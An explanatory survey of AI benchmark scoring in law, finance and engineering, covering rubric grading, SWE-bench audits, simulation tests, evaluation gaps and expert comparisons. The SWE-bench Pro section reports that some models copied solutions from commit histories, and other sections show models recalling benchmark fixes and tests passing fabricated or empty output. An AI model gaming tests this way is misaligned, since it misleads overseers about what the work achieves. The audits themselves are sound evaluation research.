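PRBench compared 20 models, and the best scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the "Hard" subsets, which contain the 300 finance tasks and 250 law tasks where the 20 models did worst on average, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Low scores on these subsets are partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

The models rank differently by category than by total score. GPT-5 led on accuracy, practical utility and handling uncertainty in both fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not among the top four overall, did very well at following instructions. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning was far ahead on disclosing legal risks and ethical limits, but GPT-5 beat it by more than 10% on procedural correctness. A law firm worried about missed deadlines would therefore choose a different model from one worried about unqualified advice to the public.

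The researchers also used software to sort the criteria into much narrower groups by the skill each one required. For advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 met 64% of the criteria and Grok 4 met 16%. In a similar finance group, the best model met 76% and Claude Opus 4.1 met 34%. These are the largest gaps the researchers chose to report, and large gaps are more likely to arise by chance in small groups of criteria. But a tax adviser would still want to know about them, and an overall score can't show them.

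Web search had a mixed effect. It raised o3's score on the hard law tasks from 0.35 to 0.40, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the hard finance tasks from 0.27 to 0.21. The researchers attribute the drops to models relying on search results instead of giving a coherent answer.

The score barely reflects a response's length. In finance, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote much shorter responses than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models but scored about as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models, so length alone didn't earn high marks. However, when a rubric consists mostly of positive criteria, a model can gain points by mentioning everything that might be on the list. It loses none for wasting the reader's time unless a rubric writer has thought to penalise a particular digression.

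### Criteria built around legal risk

*PLawBench*, a Chinese-language benchmark from a team led by Alibaba, has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items. It argues that PRBench's general scoring framework isn't designed for legal reasoning. It starts from risk instead, drawing on the EU AI Act's idea that an AI system's danger depends on the task, the context and the people affected. A legal answer can be factually correct and still harm the person who relies on it, for example by leaving out a procedural step.

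The result is six dimensions: identifying issues and facts, legal reasoning, applying legal knowledge, awareness of procedure and strategy, constructing claims and outcomes, and professional norms. Several of them closely match PRBench's law categories. The clearest difference is identifying issues and facts, which matters most in the benchmark's consultation tasks. In these tasks, a member of the public leaves out facts or uses the wrong legal term, such as saying they were "defrauded" when the offence is actually illegal fundraising. Each rubric item is a missing fact that would change the legal outcome, and the model earns the marks by asking about it. PRBench gives some credit for follow-up questions under handling uncertainty, but most of its criteria reward what the response states.

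For case analysis, PLawBench's experts mark the statutes, the facts, the reasoning and the conclusion separately. In one example, a couple divorced on paper so that they could qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental flat. They went on living together, and the question is who owns some lottery winnings. The model answered that each owns half, which is right. A model grader without a rubric gave the answer 76.5 out of 80. With the rubric, the answer got 49:

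- 10 out of 10 for the conclusion
- 24 out of 30 for the analysis
- 10 out of 20 for the facts, partly because it omitted the reason for the divorce
- 5 out of 20 for the statutes, partly because it missed the article on dividing jointly owned property

The makers picked this case to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how often a rubric changes a grade by this much. It does show how a rubric could do so, because a grader without a list of required points has no reminder to check for missing ones.

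### All-pass grading in Harvey's legal benchmark

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) uses the strictest of the three scoring rules. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, the agent gets a short instruction from a partner and a folder of documents about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent must find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect and write a memo for the deal team. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues that the task writers planted in the documents.

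The task counts as complete only if the memo meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report which finds eight out of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because the missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This argument is good for risks but less convincing for the rest of the rubrics, which also cover formatting choices and severity ratings. All-pass grading fails a memo for a badly formatted table, which a partner could fix in a minute, just as it does for a missed liability.

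*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first on 19 November 2026. The model met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks. The test uses 120 private tasks, and the final score is the average of the scores from two model graders.

Most of this gap arises because small chances of failure add up over many criteria. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all 60 about 10% of the time (0.963^60). With 20 criteria per task, it would pass 47% of tasks. To pass half of the 60-criterion tasks, it would need to meet almost 99% of criteria. Gemini 4 Argon does better than 10%, presumably because its misses are concentrated in the harder tasks. An all-pass score therefore depends on the length of the rubric as well as the quality of the work, so the same score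 on two benchmarks with rubrics of different lengths doesn't indicate equally good work.

All-pass grading also magnifies mistakes in the rubric. One impossible criterion makes every model fail the whole task, whereas under partial credit each model would lose only a mark or two. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could meet them. Up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass until then.

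Rubric writers can only list the errors they foresee, so a memo can meet every criterion and still contain an invented contract term. Marking the criteria more strictly can't fix this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Harvey's studies found that such inventions strongly influence which work lawyers prefer. The two companies therefore added a check in which graders compare each document with the source files. A single material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead the reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but scores only 8.9% because it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. The leader, Astra for Law 6.2, meets 94.4% and scores 20.8%.

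| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis (with hallucination gate) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely invents anything, moves from third to first among these four. The gate is probably the main reason, but it isn't the only one, because it cannot explain why Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher under the stricter rule. The two companies also use different tools for the agents and different models as graders.

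All-pass grading does little to distinguish the weakest models from one another. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports results from an earlier version in July, in which 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page warns that the scores don't show how close an agent came to passing. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a "near-pass" rate, which counts tasks where a model missed at most one or two criteria. This rate may be more useful to buyers, since a lawyer will review the draft anyway.

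### Cost, time and declining to answer

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in cost and speed. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open both complete 25.00% of LAB's tasks. Muse Ember costs $0.12 per task and takes about six minutes, while Muse Spark Open costs $13.63 and takes almost four hours.

CLEAR (cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability), a framework for judging AI agents in companies, has formulas for comparisons like this. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defines cost per success as total spending divided by the number of successful tasks, so it includes spending on failed tasks. By this measure, a completed LAB task costs $0.48 with Muse Ember and about $39 with Gemini 4 Argon. Neither figure includes the lawyer's time to find out which quarter of the memos is complete, and that time would cost far more than the difference between the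 two models.

Mehta's other cost measure, cost-normalised accuracy, divides accuracy by the cost in dollars and multiplies by 100. It can favour cheap systems that usually fail. The best agent in Mehta's tests succeeded on 70.3% of tasks at $0.27 each and scored 260. An agent that succeeded on 10% of tasks at $0.01 each would score 1,000.

*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, tests agents on 251 requests from corporate finance departments, such as looking up what a customer owes or writing a brief on a company. A model grader scores up to eight dimensions: accuracy, citations, clarity, depth, groundedness (whether the sources support the claims), recency, relevance and structure. Unlike PRBench, FORCE-Bench allows partial credit for a criterion. Pauli and colleagues measure accuracy only for questions about a company's own accounts, because public figures such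 as price-to-earnings ratios differ between sources.

Agents had 60 seconds for ordinary questions and 300 seconds for a brief. To measure the effect of the time limit, the researchers reran three general-purpose models at their default reasoning settings, with the 60-second limit and then with 300 seconds for everything. The shorter limit reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.7's citation score by 0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than the smaller and faster Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had time to finish, but under the 60-second limit it scored 0.27 and Haiku 0.40. Opus had scored 0.56 under the same limit in the main test, where it ran without extended thinking. More reasoning lowered its score because Opus ran out of time while still looking up records.

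GPT-5.5's score for structure also fell by 0.33, although a time limit has no obvious connection with headings and tables. An unfinished answer probably loses marks on all eight dimensions, in which case the scores are not independent evidence.

In the main results, Microsoft's own Finance Agent came first with 0.80 overall, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.67. Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the agent alongside the benchmark and used feedback on model outputs to refine the rubrics. The time limits were also those of the Finance Agent. The gap narrowed when the other models had longer to work, so the effect of the limits is better supported than the ranking.

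Most scoring also gives zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal, so guessing can only raise a model's score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 45. The first has better accuracy, but its index is 20 and the second's is 45. The second also has a much lower hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. The rate is 40 out of 40, or 100%, for the first model and 5 out of 50, or 10%, for the second.

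A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is capable. On one version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declines almost every question it can't answer. The firm therefore counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability and gives accuracy twice the weight.

### Does a combined score predict what experts want?

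CLEAR combines cost, speed, quality, assurance and reliability into one score, a weighted average that gives each 20% by default. Assurance covers security and compliance with company policy, and reliability is the chance that an agent succeeds eight times in a row. Companies can change the weights, and Mehta suggests 40% for reliability in financial services, for example.

Mehta reports that the combined score "better predicts production success", with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.41 for accuracy alone. These are correlations with the opinions of fifteen people who lead AI projects in companies. Each looked at results from 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents were to deploy, on a five-point scale. Nobody in the study put an agent into production, so the result is weaker support for scoring more than accuracy than a correlation with actual production success would be.

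Mehta also compared only six agents and does not state what each data point in the correlation represents. The paper gives a p-value of 0.03 for the correlation of 0.41, which in a standard two-sided test implies about 28 data points, but the study had six agents, 15 experts and 40 tasks. If the data points were the six agents, a correlation of 0.41 would not be statistically significant, and 0.83 would be only just significant. Mehta does not say which weights went into the combined score, or whether the experts saw each agent's cost and reliability before rating it. If they did, some of the agreement between the score and the ratings would come from their using the same information.

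Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The agent tuned for company tasks has an overall success rate of 70.3%, but its results in the six types of task, weighted by the number of tasks, average 73.4%. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 72.8%, higher than its overall success rate. According to the abstract, the most accurate agents cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones with similar performance, the same range that Mehta attributes elsewhere to a report by the software company Aisera. In Mehta's table, the most accurate agent costs 4.1 times as much as one alternative and 19 times as much as another.

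## Checking work by running it: tests in engineering

A rubric divides an expert's judgment into small parts, but a person or a model grader still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion. Engineers can often replace that judgment with a test, such as checking whether a program returns the right value or whether a simulated frame bends less than the permitted amount.

Engineering work can often be checked by running it because engineers state many requirements as behaviour that a computer can measure. Such a check needs no reference answer, so it can accept a solution that nobody foresaw. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many designs would meet the requirements, and a simulator can test any of them. But a test covers only what its author thought to measure, which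 causes many of the problems with engineering benchmarks.

### From a reported bug to a hidden test

Each SWE-bench task is built from an issue in a Python project, which is a report of a fault or a missing feature, and the pull request that resolved it, which is a set of code changes that the project's maintainers accepted. The model gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code from just before the fix. It must then write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests.

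According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench Verified task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether a patch has broken something else. A model solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

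One task is based on a report that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepts usernames ending in a line break. The developer who fixed the bug changed one symbol in each of two search patterns so that they no longer allow a final line break. A test of the fix would submit such a name and check that Django rejects it, while a regression test would check that Django still accepts an ordinary name.

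SWE-bench uses tests that the projects' programmers wrote to check particular changes, not to grade other people's solutions. Some tests were too specific, some issue descriptions were too vague, and other tests failed because of the computer's set-up, such as the version of Python. To produce SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three working independently on each, and kept 500.

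### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures lay with the models or with the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

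- In 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue never asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One faulty task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so if a correct solution uses another name, the test run crashes before any test can start. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer had fixed three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

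OpenAI audited only tasks that had given a model trouble, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on new models, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now has the label "Flawed".

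If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly which later version of Django introduced it.

OpenAI then looked for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training. For each task, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to try to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Given only the ID number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but did not report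 how much this raised scores. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

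Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and issues that left out requirements. The audit also found tests with low coverage, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%.

These figures imply that models pass many broken tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 65.9%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 14 points from broken tasks, or 8 points on the agents' lower count. Weak tests or good guesses about unstated requirements could explain this. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had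 already dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering this copying.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Even with sound tests, a project wouldn't accept a patch until a maintainer had read it. To measure the difference this makes, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated tests had passed 265 of them. METR included the 31 that failed to see whether the tests rejected good work. They did so for only one of 27 issues.

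The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approve a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not resolving the issue, which tests are supposed to catch.

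METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because projects normally expect tests with a patch. But each model had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise their work after comments. The models are also old now, and METR found only weak evidence that approval rates rise more slowly than test scores. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

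The maintainers' verdicts are not exact either, since they rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. METR also tried counting a patch as good if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from maintainers rejecting patches over finishing touches.

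### Scoring designs by simulation

Outside software, engineers can test a design by simulating it. Guo and colleagues built EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and analogue circuits. Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks, and faculty experts reviewed them. For each task, engineering software simulates the model's design and produces a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. A controller that is stable but meets only some of its performance requirements might earn 20 points. Each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that the task can be solved. In 2025 the best model, o3, passed 34.38% of attempts, and every model failed all five analogue circuit tasks.

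One design brief in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) calls for tubes with an outer diameter of exactly 25.4 mm and a maximum stress of 246.7 megapascals. It also limits how far the structure may bend near the user's helmet and how close it may come to buckling in a rollover. Most of these numbers come from finite element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates how each responds to a load.

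Mechanisms with moving parts are harder to test, because the right test depends on how the design works. An alarm clock driven by a falling weight needs someone to raise the weight first, while a clock with a mainspring needs winding. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a general test for each task in FunCADBench, a benchmark of 46 kinds of mechanism described in *Can It Actually Work?*. A model adapts the test to each design by identifying which handle to turn, what load to apply and which part to watch. A physics simulator runs the test, and a program decides the result from the recorded forces and positions. A design succeeds only if it performs every required function and its parts don't collide.

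Each model had one three-hour attempt per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 22 of the 46 tasks and Grok 4.6 on 19. Fable 5.1 did best of the four models tested, but solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks.

These results come from agents that could run the structured tests and revise their designs. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a simulator but left them to devise their own tests, Astra solved 8 tasks and Grok 10. There, Astra designed an alarm clock and tested its timekeeping for ten simulated minutes and, separately, its striker. It never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm in sequence, and in the finished design the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. Some of the gain from the structured tests probably came from the agents practising on the same general tests that decided the final score.

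Whether a design passes also depends on more than physics. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, adapted the final tests for every design. The simulator can replace details such as the contact between gear teeth with simpler equations, and Zhang and colleagues built and tested only selected prototypes.

### When the output is right and the design is wrong

Chip designers can check a circuit against an exact answer, bit by bit. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can design hardware that runs a language model. The hardware produces one word or part of a word at a time and stores values to reuse in later steps. A reference program gives the correct output and stored values at every step. The evaluator accepts a design only if it passes a series of checks, including public tests, hidden tests on new sequences and confirmation that software can convert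 the code into a working circuit.

On a second set of tasks, the agent starts with a correct design and must make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more circuitry. The overall score multiplies the two success rates, so an agent can't make up for failure in one by doing well in the other:

| Agent | Designs accepted as correct | Correct designs improved | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52.2% | 47.9% | 25.0 |
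| Sol 5.6 | 62.4% | 39.3% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 52.4% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 57.1% | 28.9% | 16.5 |

Wang and colleagues built a small example to show why the stored values matter. In this example, a circuit saves a result before the next part is ready to take it, and so saves the same result twice. The stored values are wrong from step 2, but the circuit still chooses the right word until step 6. The circuit would therefore pass a test that compares only the chosen words for the first five steps.

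They then regraded 69 designs that the evaluator had accepted, using new sequences and harder conditions. Within the 32 steps covered by the original tests, 45 of the 69 failed at least once. Failures were rare within each design, since 96% of the 2,208 test sequences still gave exact results. Of the 85 test sequences that failed, 9 differed from the original tests only in the sequence. The others added memory delays, a reset after use or a different starting position. In 17 of the 85, the output was right throughout and only the stored values were wrong.

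### A record of what a score covers

In AIChipBench, the hardware must get its stored values right, and the benchmark includes tests for them. In other benchmarks, the scoring may omit something the task plainly requires, and readers can't easily tell. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a one-page record with four fields. Three come from research on how people divide up work, rely on the materials around them and hand results to one another, and the fourth comes from the theory of validity in testing.

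The worked example is a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. The agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records, users.csv, to a local imitation of Amazon's cloud storage.

| Field | What to record | The upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | users.csv, login details and a running storage service. The task ends before deployment |
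| Required work product | What the next person or system must receive | A working script, and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
| Evaluated result | The part of the work product that the scoring checks | Six tests that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

For the first field, Hua and colleagues grouped O*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities, such as analysis, inspection and advising. An activity is broader than a task but narrower than an occupation, and the same activity can appear in many jobs. They record the setting separately because it can change the work. For example, someone drafting a grant review from a prepared folder doesn't have to search an archive for the evidence, because somebody else has already selected it.

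Comparing the last two fields reveals the fault in the upload task. Hua and colleagues ran the official solution and three altered versions. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All four solutions passed all six tests. When they added one check that compared the uploaded rows with users.csv, the official solution still passed and the other three failed.

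The six tests give the same result on the same script every time, but they check only that a file exists in the right format, not that the script transferred the required records. A company that relied on the passing score could end up with a database full of invented customers.

### Evaluation gaps and scope boundaries

No benchmark checks everything that a job involves, so Hua and colleagues give a rule for deciding which omissions are faults, based on where the unchecked requirement comes from. If the task materials state the requirement, or if it follows directly from what the makers claim to measure, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the makers should add a check or claim less. If the requirement comes only from an analyst's knowledge of how such work is normally done, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the makers claim, but it doesn't support broader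 conclusions.

The instructions for the upload task name users.csv, so the missing comparison is an evaluation gap. OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury bulletins, also has gaps. One question requires an inflation-adjusted comparison of defence spending in 1940 and 1953, and the scoring checks only the final number. The benchmark's makers say it tests reasoning grounded in the documents, but a model that had memorised the answer would get full marks.

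One GDPval task, which is to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants, has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. In practice, an agency would also need a record of who approved the tool and a way to archive it. Neither requirement appears in the task or in OpenAI's claims, so leaving them out is a scope boundary. The prompt includes an exception for conflicts of interest, but the public rubric doesn't check it. This is an evaluation gap in the rubric scores, though not necessarily in GDPval's expert comparisons.

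The rule is practical because anyone can look up the instructions and claims, but it depends on how precisely the makers wrote them. OpenAI describes GDPval's tasks as realistic and economically valuable, and a strict reader could argue that realistic grant work includes approval. Makers can also close a gap between their claims and their benchmark by claiming less, without improving the benchmark, though this would at least make the score's meaning clear to buyers.

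The record has also had limited independent use so far, and the three researchers whose answers were compared all helped write the proposal. The second researcher filled in the four fields for the three benchmarks and fully matched the first researcher's answers on 7 of 12 entries and partly matched them on the other 5. After the team clarified its definitions, the third researcher fully matched the published version on 10 of 12.

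Hua and colleagues then read the test code for all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, which involve connecting business software and cloud services. They examined whether the tests compare the output with the source data it should be based on. In 12 tasks, the tests check every part of the output that should come from the source. They check only some of these parts in 10 tasks and none in 3, so an output could contain altered source data and still pass in these 13 tasks.

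Two researchers classified the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of 25. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.73. A third researcher then agreed with the final classification of all 25, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had refined its definitions on those same tasks.

Of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks, 11 produce collections of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. One task is to archive support tickets from a system called Zammad. A script can pass all 14 tests without contacting Zammad, by uploading a table with headings but no rows and reporting that it archived zero tickets.

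For 11 of the 13 tasks, the researchers judged what the tests would allow by reading the code, without running a faulty script. They also did not examine models' submissions, so the audit does not show how many passing scores are undeserved.

### Testing the tests

Benchmark makers can look for such gaps before release by running the tests on work they know is wrong. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They put small faults in a correct program, such as a reversed comparison, and count how many the tests catch.

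Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, applied the method to RTLLM, a widely used benchmark of chip design. Of its 50 public designs, 46 were suitable for the audit. For 72% of them, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the planted faults, the minimum Bhadra chose. For three designs, they caught none. In two of those three, the missed faults included one that inverted a main output, so it was 0 whenever it should have been 1.

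Bhadra's own benchmark also has tasks below the 95% minimum. An early count put all 60 of its chip-generation tasks above it, but after corrections to the method only 46 were. Bhadra had rewritten the tests for ten tasks to reach the minimum, and seven of these still fail. Part of the rewriting excluded planted faults from the count instead of making the tests catch them.

Wang and colleagues planted 48 faults to check AIChipBench's evaluator. The full evaluator caught 43 of them, while the public tests alone caught 3. The full evaluator also accepted every repaired version. This matters because a test that requires a particular function name can catch many planted faults and still reject correct work, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. To find that problem, benchmark makers need several different correct solutions, but they usually have only the original.

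When a benchmark's answers are private, only its makers can find out how much its tests miss. NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions to its chip-design benchmark, CVDP, so that developers cannot train models on them. Bhadra therefore had no correct designs in which to plant faults and could not audit the benchmark.

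## Expert graders and the models that stand in for them

A program can run code or simulate a frame, but it can't determine whether a legal memo gives good advice. A qualified person has to judge that, either by marking the memo against a rubric or by comparing it with another memo. Comparison needs no list of criteria, so the expert can weigh everything at once, including qualities nobody thought to write down, and give a single verdict.

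### How GDPval's experts compare work

GDPval's graders work in the occupation that the task comes from. They read the request and its files, rank two or more unlabelled work products, one of them by a human professional, and write down their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade every result, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model could take about 2,000 hours of expert time.

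The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style and content unchanged, so the work was not fully anonymous. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a model, or could tell that a machine had written the document, might have let an opinion about AI affect the verdict.

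Experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so if one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, their agreement is 0.5.

Random verdicts would produce a fairly high agreement rate by this measure. If two graders each chose at random, favouring the human 50% of the time, the model 40% of the time and a tie 10% of the time, they would agree 51% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and these experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the new ratings.

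### From comparisons to a ranking

The simplest summary of many comparisons is a win rate. In the original GDPval tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work products rated as good as the professional's or better. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also gives a rate that excludes ties, so readers need to check which of the two a company is quoting.

Win rates are easy to compare in GDPval because every model faces the same human work. When models face one another in different pairings, a model can get a high win rate by meeting weak opponents. Researchers then often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, *s*, and assumes that:

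chance that A beats B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should beat B 75% of the time. If B is also three times as strong as C, A is nine times as strong as C and should beat it 90% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains agents on office work, reports Elo ratings on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval graded by a model. Its two best agents scored 1612 and 1565. A 47-point lead means the better one should win about 57% of their comparisons. A much weaker model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 661, with a 95% confidence interval from 363 to 792. The interval is probably so wide because it is hard to estimate how weak a model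 is when it loses nearly every comparison.

Ratings like these are relative, so a bad memo can win if it is compared with a worse one. GDPval partly avoids this problem by comparing models' work with a professional's.

### JudgmentBench: both methods on the same tasks

JudgmentBench, which appeared in May 2026, compares the two methods. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, along with their existing rubrics. To get documents whose quality they knew in advance without relying on either method, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write all of them at specified quality levels. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

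The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The methods alternated from task to task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
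|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "good" overall | 83% | 53% |
| Median time per judgment (minutes) | 1.92 | 4.73 |

For the first row, Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task into one ranking of the three levels. A correlation of 1 means that this ranking matched the intended one exactly, and −1 means that it was the reverse. Comparisons do much better in this row than in the second because each task had about 50 of them. If lawyers pick the intended winner two times out of three and make different mistakes, the pooled result will usually be right. Pooling rubric scores helps less, because more scores can't make up for a rubric that doesn't separate the levels.

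The rubrics mostly did not separate documents from different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the points these documents received on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. They also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness. A document with better judgment or more nuance could therefore earn few extra points.

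### What the JudgmentBench result depends on

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one, so a lawyer could have matched the intended order almost perfectly by always picking the longer document. In the median task, the excellent versions were about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. The researchers replaced the weaker document in each pair with another from the same quality level that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent document won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time and 43.7% the second.

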